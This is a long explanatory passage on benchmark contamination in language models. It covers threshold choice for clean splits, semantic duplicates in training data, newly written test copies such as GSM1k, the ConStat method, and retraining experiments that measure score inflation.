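Choosing the threshold with the highest z-score makes chance differences look significant. Medical researchers have long had this problem with tumor markers when they divide patients at whichever marker level gives the lowest p-value. According to *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998), this raises the false positive rate from 5% to around 40%, and a p-value of 0.002 found this way is no stronger evidence than an ordinary 0.05.

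A p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1. In the table above, the longest-match averages for the first five benchmarks are far above that threshold, GSM8K's is slightly above it, and the other four are below it. The threshold is somewhat too strict here, because Singh and colleagues looked only for positive gaps and their formula understates z. Even so, of the net 17 more affected pairs that longest-match found than PaLM's rule, 11 come from GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, where the evidence is fairly weak, though it is much stronger on MMLU.

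The search also exaggerates the gap, especially on small tests. With half of the items flagged, the standard error of the gap can be as large as 3.9 points on HumanEval's 164 problems but only 0.5 points on HellaSwag's 10,042 items. Picking the best of many thresholds could therefore add several points to the gap on HumanEval but very little on HellaSwag. Developers could remove this bias by choosing the threshold on one half of the items and measuring the gap on the other.

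Singh and colleagues warn that comparing many rules by their highest z-score can produce spurious results, and they use the plots as a check. On MATH, for example, the z-scores suggested an effect for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model but not for the 13-billion-parameter one, although the two lines looked very similar.

### Does the search find leaked items or easy ones?

Measuring the gap on a separate half of the test would not help if the rule tends to flag easy items, because the flagged items would be easy in both halves. Suppose a second rule for the 100-problem test flags 50 short, formulaic problems, none of them leaked, and the model solves 40 of them. The clean split holds the other 50, including all ten leaked problems, and the model solves 24 of those. Its clean score is therefore 48%, 16 points below its full score of 64%. A search for the largest gap would select this rule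 over one that flagged exactly the ten leaked problems and gave a gap of four points.

Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, likewise argue that researchers must account for item difficulty when measuring contamination. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but reply that researchers should compare only rules that are likely to detect contamination in the first place, and that a rule that only picked out easy items would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks.

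That reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the same bias can affect many benchmarks. Longest-match thresholds are shares of an item's length, and for the Llama 1 models on MMLU they were 8% to 9%. At 8%, a match of just over eight tokens flags a 100-token question, while a 200-token question needs a match of more than 16. If long and short questions have matches of similar length, the long ones are more likely to stay in the clean split. If long questions are also harder, the clean score drops even without a leak.

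Two analyses of the largest Llama 1 model disagree about MMLU. The open-source contamination report, which searched the web for whole questions, gives figures that imply the full and clean scores were within half a point of each other. Singh and colleagues estimated a gap of at least ten points. Fragments that the web search could not detect may have helped the model a great deal, or longest-match may have separated easy questions from hard ones, but neither analysis shows which happened.

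On HellaSwag and PIQA, the search may be more likely to flag items that the model would get right anyway. Singh and colleagues searched for each question with its correct answer but not with the wrong ones. A common phrase in the correct answer makes the rule more likely to flag the item. It also makes the model more likely to choose that answer, even if the item never leaked, because the model picks the most probable text on these tests. Consistent with this, the gap rose faster as the flagged share grew when Singh and colleagues counted only matches within the answer. They question whether all these matches are true positives, since some may instead reflect the limits of this way of scoring.

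BIG-Bench Hard, which has the largest gap at 25 points, pools 23 tasks, from evaluating logical expressions to sorting words alphabetically. Items within a task often share a template, so a matching rule could flag most of one task and little of another. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in difficulty between tasks. Comparing flagged and clean items within each task would show how large that part is.

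### A trial on models with known leaks

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested this way of choosing thresholds on models whose leaks they knew. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The training was the same except that one model's data also contained items from several benchmarks, repeated between 1 and 256 times. The researchers assembled many 500-item tests from these benchmarks, with 30% of the items in each test leaked to that model. They treated the other model's score on the same items as the correct answer.

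They chose the threshold that gave the highest z-score, as Singh and colleagues had done, but ranked the items by Min-K%++ instead of overlap. Min-K%++ uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text's least expected tokens to estimate whether the text was in its training data. The errors below are typical distances from the correct score, in percentage points, when the leaked items were a random sample.

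| Benchmark | Copies of each leaked item | Error of the full score | Error of the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| MMLU | 16 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| MMLU | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| PIQA | 16 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| PIQA | 64 or 256 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| HellaSwag | 16 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| HellaSwag | 64 or 256 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

The clean score was closer to the true score only on MMLU with 16 or more copies. With a single copy, scores were hardly inflated, so the errors of 7 to 10 points must come mostly from subtracting inflation that did not exist. In most settings, the chosen threshold flagged about 60% of the items, twice the share that had leaked.

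These errors would probably be smaller with overlap rules. Min-K%++ uses the tested model's own probabilities for the question and answer, so it tends to give high scores to items the model finds easy, whereas an overlap search doesn't use the model. But the result shows that searching for the largest gap can produce a sizable one where almost none exists.

A clean split can understate inflation even when the detector works well. In the same experiment, Wei and colleagues also built MMLU tests in which the leaked items were those that were hard for the uncontaminated model. The full score on these tests was off by 29.2 points. A detector calibrated on deliberately leaked items could identify such heavily repeated copies almost perfectly, but giving the suspected items less weight still left an error of 22.3 points because most of the remaining items were easier.

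### Contamination that has no effect

Singh and colleagues treat matches that do not raise the score as false positives. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, the loosest settings flagged up to about 90% of the items for the Pythia models without producing a significant score gap, so those matches do not count as contamination. The researchers point out that the items may still have leaked and that the Pythia models may have been unable to benefit, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to memorize them.

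A method that chooses its definition of contamination by the size of the effect cannot test the explanation GPT-3's developers offered, that contamination may be real and still have little effect. For the same reason, the shares of items that Singh and colleagues flagged are not estimates of how many items leaked.

Singh and colleagues studied only base models, and they note that post-training might change how much a model benefits from text in its pretraining data. They also acknowledge that their results are correlational. To confirm them, someone would have to remove the flagged text, retrain the model and see whether its score drops by a similar amount.

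In a controlled experiment on translation, *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit et al., 2025) found that leaking test sentences together with their translations raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points. Leaking only the sentences or only the translations generally had smaller and less consistent effects. Complete leaks can therefore inflate scores as much as Singh and colleagues estimate, at least in translation. But if partial leaks are similarly weak on other tests, an eight-token fragment of a question is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap unless the training data also contained more of the item.

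### How later work chose its thresholds

Meta used the approach in its own analysis of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method as largely following the suggestions of Singh and colleagues, but Meta departed from two of them. It did not use longest-match, and it applied the same thresholds to all three model sizes, whereas Singh and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each model. Sharing a threshold makes chance less likely to enlarge the gap, but it does not correct for flagged items that are easier. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also applies Singh and colleagues' gap measure, to MMLU.

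Researchers can avoid the circularity by setting the threshold without looking at model scores. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, two annotators with relevant expertise labeled 180 claims as contaminated or uncontaminated, and the researchers chose the threshold that best reproduced those labels. Even at that threshold, their two measures of similarity in meaning agreed with the annotators on only 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims.

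## Checking for reworded items and gains that spread to the clean split

All the matching rules so far look for shared wording. If a test question appears in the training data in different words, the rules don't flag it at any threshold, and it stays in the clean split. Even a question with no counterpart in the training data may not be a fair test if the model learned from other questions in the same benchmark during training.

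### Rewording a whole test

In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues reworded the questions in MMLU and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 85.9 on the original test, while Llama 2's model of the same size scores about 55. They got similar results on HumanEval and GSM8K. N-gram matching caught neither paraphrased nor translated questions, so a developer who relied on it would have flagged nothing and found no gap between the full and clean scores, both 85.9.

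The researchers also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method had trouble distinguishing a reworded US history question from other questions in the same subject, and one embedding model failed on translations. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the closest training texts for each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was a rewording. On 200 pairs of questions, half reworded and half random, this was the only method that produced no false positives.

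Leaking a whole test on purpose doesn't show that ordinary training data contain many reworded items. But Yang and colleagues used their detector to find some in public datasets, including CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples generated by a GPT model. They also found some in the code collection used to train StarCoder, even though its developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's problem descriptions or solutions.

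### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers reworded questions and more general problems that include the test question as a special case. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Its duplicate in the training data performs the same task with different variable names and a different algorithm.

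The researchers computed embeddings for all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They also embedded the problems in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and took the 100 closest training texts to each problem from each of five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each text was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the flagged texts. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

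Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. The CodeForces figure could also be too high. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1.4% of them would find a "duplicate" for 76% of the problems even if none existed. In a hand-labeled sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the figure's accuracy depends on how many of those errors the second judge caught. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose single closest text was a duplicate. False positives can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the closely matching texts there were duplicates.

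The usual filters would have removed few of these texts. GPT-3's 13-gram rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones, and GPT-4's 50-character rule caught 6.5% and 0.3%. Together, all the methods the researchers tried caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

### NVIDIA's AI judge

NVIDIA's filter for its Nemotron 3.5 models, published in October 2026, uses a language model much as Yang and colleagues did. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the filter picks about 20 post-training samples for each benchmark question, based on shared n-grams and similar embeddings. If a sample and a question are similar enough, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 classifies how they are related and rates, from 0 to 4, how unfair an advantage the sample would give. NVIDIA deletes samples rated 3 or 4 if they are also classified as a copy, a paraphrase, or a leak of the answer or the method.

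The 20,671 deleted samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6.0%). More than two-thirds of these questions came from MMLU-Pro, but the filter also found matches for a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some of those problems appeared in Chinese translation, with the question changed to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Eight of the 30 benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had no matches.

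NVIDIA tested the filter on about 14,000 altered copies of questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On the Terminal-Bench copies, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3%, embeddings found 61.2% and the judge found 87.5%. The judge found 79.1% of the GPQA copies and wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Together, the three methods found over 93% of the paraphrases in both benchmarks but only 65% to 74% of the copies that stated the problem in more general terms. The filter probably finds fewer in practice, because the judge only checks samples that the first search returns.

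The judge's instructions also show how hard it is to define a leak. They count a training problem as a leak of the method if it differs from the test question only in surface details or numbers, which is true of many textbook exercises. It therefore matters how much such problems raise a model's scores, and a filter cannot measure that.

### Gains on items that never leaked

Spiesberger and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Olmo 3, which means giving the existing model a short extra round of training. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. They also ran a control test from a related field for each benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories; ARC-Challenge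 for ZebraLogic, which consists of logic-grid puzzles; and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and starting score | Training data | Leaked half | Other half | Control test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, 66.0 | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
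| ZebraLogic, 36.9 | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, 46.4 | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 22 points on both halves after training on only one of them. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised scores almost only on the leaked problems, while training on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of the test word for word, an error its developers have since fixed.

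Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates barely changed the scores on MuSR and MBPP, so a similar subject isn't enough to raise them. But part of the MuSR gain from training on duplicates may come from the worked solutions rather than the leaked questions, since solutions written by a better model produced larger gains.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem, so they fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR questions. The table shows how many points higher these models scored than otherwise identical models trained on clean data, after ten passes through the examples.

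| Model | Lead on the leaked half | Lead on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

An earlier draft of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), gives 13 to 19 points for the other half in its abstract, but its detailed results match these. The larger figures probably measure improvement over the models' scores before fine-tuning, because the clean versions of the two Qwen models also improved by about eight points on that half.

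The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, Olmo 3 had no lead on the unleaked questions, while both Qwen models already had a significant one. Part of Olmo 3's later lead arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The duplication rate may also be less realistic than it sounds. MuSR has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so the rate comes from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. At four in 10,000 per problem, duplicates of the 420 MBPP problems in the first experiment would make up about 17% of all training examples, unless single examples often match several problems. In the MuSR experiment, each example duplicated just one question, and the duplicates made up 5% of the data, which is a lot for one small benchmark.

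### How the gap disappears

If training on leaked items also improves a model's answers to the other items, the full and clean scores rise together. Suppose a share c of the items leaked, the model gains b points on them and s points on the rest, and the overlap rule flags exactly the leaked items. If the two groups are equally hard, the full score rises by c × b + (1 − c) × s, but the gap between the full and clean scores is only c × (b − s).

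The table below applies this to a test of 100 problems, 50 of which leaked. Without the leak, the model would solve 60% of them.

| Gain on leaked problems | Gain on the others | Full score | Clean score | Real rise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

As more of the gain spreads to the clean split, the full score rises and the gap between the full and clean scores shrinks. A better matching rule would not help, because the rule in this example makes no mistakes.

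Spiesberger and colleagues' first experiment comes close to the last row. After training on exact copies of half of MuSR, the model would have had a full score of 87.6% and a clean score of 87.3%, a gap of 0.3 points, although the full score had risen by 21.6 points. A clean split would have worked much better with exact copies of MBPP problems, with a gap of 7.1 points for a rise of 9.5 points. With semantic duplicates of MBPP problems, the gap would have been 0.8 points for a rise of 8.0 points.

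### Inflation or learning

It is debatable whether gains on unleaked items are inflation. A benchmark samples a kind of problem, and a model that gets better at unseen problems of that kind has learned something. Students who practice on old exam papers are not cheating, and training on a benchmark's official training set is legitimate. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that developers may simply want to cover every common task in training. A model could then be useful even if it generalizes only to problems much like those it trained on. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items also raised the model's HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so it seems to have learned more than features specific to one test.

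The argument for calling it inflation is that people treat benchmark scores as evidence of broader abilities. A high MuSR score is supposed to mean that a model reasons well about stories in general, but the 22-point gain on MuSR came with no significant gain on TrueDetective, which also requires solving mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. Their evidence is limited, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard for the model may not register a real improvement.

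Spiesberger and colleagues also reply that developers who train on everything a test covers should say so, because the score then no longer measures how a model handles unfamiliar problems. This is reasonable whatever one calls the gain. A score of 88% on MuSR after such training predicts well how the model will do on new MuSR questions, but comparing it with the score of a model without that training would be misleading.

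### GSM1k, a newly written copy of GSM8K

Researchers can avoid matching rules by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does worse on the new questions than on the old ones, its old score was probably inflated. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without using language models.

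To match GSM8K's difficulty, the researchers showed each problem writer three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps to solve and asked for a new one that takes that many. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Finally, they dropped problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

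They then checked how similar the two tests were. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder, but with so few people, the comparison could easily miss a difference of several percent. Two models whose training data are older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests, but this is weak evidence too, because such models can solve very few of these problems.

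Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop appeared in almost every size and release of Microsoft's Phi models and of Mistral's models. The leading models of 2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of them had memorized part of the test. But the correlation was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization probably doesn't fully explain the drops.

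Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the best models showed no drop because their developers had filtered their training data more carefully, or because the models had learned to reason well enough that having seen the test made no difference. They favored the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

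Later work has mostly urged caution about the cause of the drops. *Excess Separability* points out that a drop could come from memorization, from differences between the two tests, or from a model having adapted to GSM8K's style. It proposes training a simple classifier on surface features of the questions. If the classifier can tell the two tests apart, every comparison between them needs a caveat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the GSM1k results don't separate contamination from other explanations.

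*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses GSM1k to check a newer family of models, SDAR-Chat. It reports drops of 2 to 7 points from GSM8K to GSM1k and describes them as a sign of possible contamination. One model with 4 billion parameters scored 86.1% on GSM8K and 82.6% on GSM1k. The standard error of the difference between tests of this size is about 1.5 points, so this 3.5-point drop is probably real, but a 2-point drop could easily be chance.

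GSM1k will also become less useful over time. Zhang and colleagues kept it private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. Models trained on newer data may therefore have seen it.

### ConStat

Writing a test exactly as hard as an old one takes a lot of work, and nobody can be sure that they have succeeded. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) avoids the need for an exact match by using other models to correct for the difference in difficulty. It also defines contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its score on a similar test would predict.

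The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference test and a varied set of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Score all the reference models on both tests. Sort the scores on each test separately and pair them by rank, so that the fifth-best score on one test corresponds to the fifth-best on the other. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
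3. Look up the suspected model's reference score on the curve to find its expected score on the original benchmark.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one. Repeat the calculation with randomly resampled models and questions to see how much the result varies by chance.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test. According to the curve, models at that level usually score 37% on the original benchmark, which is much harder. This model scores 72% on it, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the reference score from the benchmark score would have given 12 points.

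Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or on rewordings of them. The method detected 98% of the models when the reference test used newly generated questions, while the best earlier method detected 71%. It detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording when the reference test used reworded questions. On GSM8K, the measured inflation was less than half as large with reworded questions as with new ones, because models that had memorized a question could often answer a rewording of it.

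For released models, the method's estimates of inflation were mostly moderate. With new questions as the reference, the estimate was 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, in line with the drops that Zhang and colleagues found for Mistral's models. It was about 6 points for Yi 34B on HellaSwag and ARC, and about 9 points on GSM8K for three 7-billion-parameter models at the top of a public leaderboard. The leaderboard models may not have trained on the test, because picking the top scorers from thousands of models also favors scores that are too high.

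Using ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated 3.4 points of inflation on HellaSwag for the largest Llama 2 chat model, close to the 2.5-point gap that Meta's clean split had shown for the base model. But they found no significant inflation on HellaSwag for an early Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, whereas Meta's clean split for Llama 3 gave a gap of over 14 points. This suggests that much of Meta's gap came from the flagged items being easier. Alternatively, the reference models may have been trained on HellaSwag too, since ConStat can't detect inflation that they share with the tested model.

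Newly written questions reveal inflation from leaked items that a matching rule missed, but only if the model does better on those items than on others of the same kind. They miss any gain that spreads to the other items. In the MuSR experiment, the model did equally well on leaked and unleaked items, so it would probably have done just as well on newly written MuSR questions. ConStat's trial could not have revealed this weakness, because Dekoninck and colleagues took the difference between leaked and unleaked halves of a benchmark as the true effect, and that difference also leaves out any gain that reaches both halves.

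Researchers need a different benchmark for the same ability to detect such gains, and those comparisons are hard to interpret. When Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, as the reference for GSM8K, they estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by 36 points. They suspect that the difference in format is largely responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2 does well for its size, while their version of MathQA requires it to choose an answer immediately.

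## Training again without the overlapping text

Researchers who have the training data can check for inflation more directly than with a clean split or a new test. They delete the text that overlaps with a benchmark, train a second model in the same way, and give both models the full test. The difference between the two scores measures how much the deleted text raised the first model's score. A clean split compares one model's results on items it may have seen with its results on other items, so the comparison can be skewed if the flagged items are easier or harder than the rest. Retraining avoids this problem because both models answer the same items.

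Retraining also measures gains that spread to other items. In the earlier example, a leak of 50 problems raised the model's score on all 100 by 20 points, but the gap between the clean and full scores was zero. A second model trained without the leaked problems would score 60% instead of 80%, so comparing the two models would show the full 20-point gain.

Retraining still doesn't measure the effect of leaked copies that the search misses, because both models train on them. If a share c of the items leaked, the leak raises the model's score on those items by b points, and the search finds a share r of them, then retraining lowers the overall score by r × c × b. The table applies this formula to the earlier test of 100 problems, where the model solves 60% of unseen problems and the search finds half of the leaked ones.

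| Leaked problems | Real inflation | Gap with a clean split | Fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 90 | 36 | 3.3 | 18 |

Retraining always recovers half of the inflation here, even when missed copies make up most of the clean split. But it is expensive, and it adds a source of error that re-scoring doesn't have. Two models trained on the same data get slightly different scores, because training starts from random values and processes the documents in random order.

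### Models trained from scratch

*DataComp-LM* compares models trained with and without text that overlaps MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers looked for web pages that contained a test question and at least one of its answer options, then deleted the matching text and kept the rest of the page. For MMLU, they searched only for the last sentence of each question to avoid missing questions with different formatting, but this produced many false positives. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 280 billion tokens of the cleaned data scored slightly higher on both tests than the model trained on the original data.

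*Infini-gram mini* showed that the dataset contained MMLU questions. But the full dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, and the model trained on about 7% of that amount, so it probably missed most questions that occur only once. The comparison is therefore better evidence about widely copied questions than about rare ones.

Two other groups retrained models to check whether their methods for selecting training documents had raised scores by favoring documents that contained test items. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer et al., 2025), the researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 119 billion tokens of English or French web text, with and without their filter. They then repeated the training after deleting the 0.14% to 0.19% of documents that shared a 13-gram with a test.

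*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* studies a filter that keeps documents whose words occur about as often as they do in seven target tests. The researchers deleted the 0.13% of documents that shared a 13-gram with the tests from a collection of 630 million. They then selected documents again in three ways (with their filter, at random, and with an older filter called DSIR) and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of each selection.

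All results in the table are in percent. The averages for Messmer and colleagues are calculated from their scores on individual tests, and the changes are calculated before rounding.

| Comparison | Test | With overlap | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* | MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 | +0.9 |
| *DataComp-LM* | HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 | +0.5 |
| Messmer and colleagues, English, filtered | Average of 9 | 46.0 | 45.1 | −1.0 |
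| Messmer and colleagues, English, unfiltered | Average of 9 | 43.1 | 42.8 | −0.3 |
| Messmer and colleagues, French, filtered | Average of 9 | 34.5 | 34.7 | +0.3 |
| Messmer and colleagues, French, unfiltered | Average of 9 | 33.3 | 34.1 | +0.8 |
| *The Lexical Imprint*, filtered | Average of 7 | 62.4 | 62.2 | −0.2 |
| *The Lexical Imprint*, random | Average of 7 | 58.3 | 58.8 | +0.5 |
| *The Lexical Imprint*, DSIR | Average of 7 | 59.4 | 59.9 | +0.5 |

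No score changed by more than a point, and six of the nine rose. Removing leaked answers from the training data can't make a model better at a test, so most of these rises are probably due to chance.

### How much two training runs differ by chance

*The Lexical Imprint* gives a good idea of the noise, because it trained each of its original models three times with different random seeds. For the model trained on random text, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.56 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × 0.56, or about 0.8 points, so a half-point change could easily be noise. Scores on individual tests can vary more. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, the standard deviation was 1.4 points, so the standard error of a difference is about two points.

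*DataComp-LM* acknowledges that its researchers could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. It also reports two MMLU scores, 51.8 and 50.8, for models of the same size trained on the same amount of the same dataset. If these come from separate runs, chance alone can produce a difference as large as the 0.9-point change after removing the overlapping text.

When Messmer and colleagues removed overlapping documents, scores on individual tests varied widely in both directions. The filtered English model's score on TriviaQA fell from 8.2% to 3.8%, which accounts for about half of the fall in its average and could be due to lost memorization. But the unfiltered French model's score on FQuAD, a French reading test, rose from 24.0% to 28.9%, which a leak can't explain. With one run for each condition, the TriviaQA result is only weak evidence of a leak.

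Both groups mainly wanted to know how far the model trained on filtered text led the model trained on unfiltered or random text. After the overlapping text was removed, the lead shrank from 2.9 to 2.3 points in English, from 1.2 to 0.6 in French, and from 4.1 to 3.4 in *The Lexical Imprint*. This pattern is more suggestive, because filters for high-quality text may also favor text from benchmarks. Still, all three leads would shrink by chance one time in eight, and in French the filter had not increased the share of overlapping documents.

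*The Lexical Imprint* applies both methods to the same models. Re-scoring without the flagged items raised the lead from 4.13 to 4.16 points, while retraining without the overlapping text lowered it to 3.40. Re-scoring could hardly have changed the lead more, because only 0.4% of the items were flagged. Retraining has no such limit, but the standard error of the 0.73-point change is about 0.9 points if the runs vary independently. Detectable overlap could account for a point or two of the lead, but not all of it.

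The researchers checked only for shared 13-grams, so reworded test items would have stayed in the training data. Their conclusion that they have ruled out contamination as an explanation for the lead is therefore too strong, because it assumes that the training data had no overlap with the test items and that the model couldn't have memorized them.

### Olmo 3's two midtraining runs

The clearest effects came from an experiment on a later stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics, code, and questions with answers, a stage developers call midtraining. The institute searched for test items mainly in the midtraining data because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

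Its search program, decon, which the K2 Team later used for *K2-Horizon*, compares the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately. If a test item has all three, the question normally counts for 70% of the score, the answer 20% and the passage 10%, with adjustments for length. A document that contains only the passage therefore does not count as contaminated. In every match that GPT-3's developers inspected for DROP and SQuAD, the document contained only the passage. An early version of decon handled both tests incorrectly, and its developers fixed this by matching the parts separately.

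The program found a great deal of overlap, some of it obvious. Many training documents were benchmark items inserted into templates, and some sources contained complete validation or test sets. Much of the overlap came from existing public datasets, such as Flan, a collection of instruction-training examples built from benchmarks.

The developers then ran midtraining on the 100 billion tokens twice, once with the overlapping documents and once without them. The comparison needed both runs because the developers were also improving the data in other ways. The average score of their candidate mixtures rose from 50.7 in the third round to 53.1 in the fifth, although only the fifth had been decontaminated. Comparing those rounds alone would have made it look as if removing test items raised the scores.

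*Olmo 3* compared two runs and reported that removing the overlapping text substantially lowered scores on some tests, including DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of competition mathematics problems taken from MATH. Scores on other tests stayed the same or improved, although their items had also been in the training data.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Some scores could hardly have changed because they were already near zero, which is called a floor effect. On one contaminated benchmark, a set of 180 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, the model solved almost none with or without the overlap. It has to write a complete program that passes the tests, so remembering part of a solution may earn nothing. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that longer solutions are exponentially harder to memorize than shorter ones.

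SQuAD shows the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. The institute used it in two forms, one where the model writes a short answer and one where it chooses from several options, with the wrong ones written by another model. Removing the overlap lowered the score on the written form, but on the multiple-choice form the model answered nearly everything correctly in both runs. A model that would score 97% without a leak can gain at most three points, even from a complete leak.

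A near-zero effect at the floor or the ceiling means that the leak did not inflate that score. The model may still have learned something from the leaked items, as the two forms of SQuAD show. A stronger model might also benefit from the same LeetCode solutions if it could remember more of them.

The same effects can hide inflation when developers use a clean split. A model that solves no LeetCode problems scores zero on both the flagged and the clean items, and a model that gets nearly every SQuAD question right can show almost no difference between them. In both cases, the gap is close to zero for reasons unrelated to the matching rule. Developers can recognize these cases from the scores, without retraining.

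### A complete leak of GSM8K without a gain

The GSM8K result is harder to explain. The program found that every test item had leaked into Olmo 3's midtraining data, but the model scored better on the test after the developers removed the leaked items. A clean split could not have addressed this case, because no clean items would have been left.

The developers of Marin 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reported much the same thing. They trained it on about 6.4 trillion tokens, according to *Training Marin 32B* on the Google Open Source Blog (2025). In their retrospective, they describe finding GSM8K in the data for the cooldown, the last part of training, when the model's adjustments gradually shrink. It came from a stored copy of Dolmino, the Allen Institute's midtraining dataset. The two cases may therefore share some leaked text, which would make them less independent than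 they seem.

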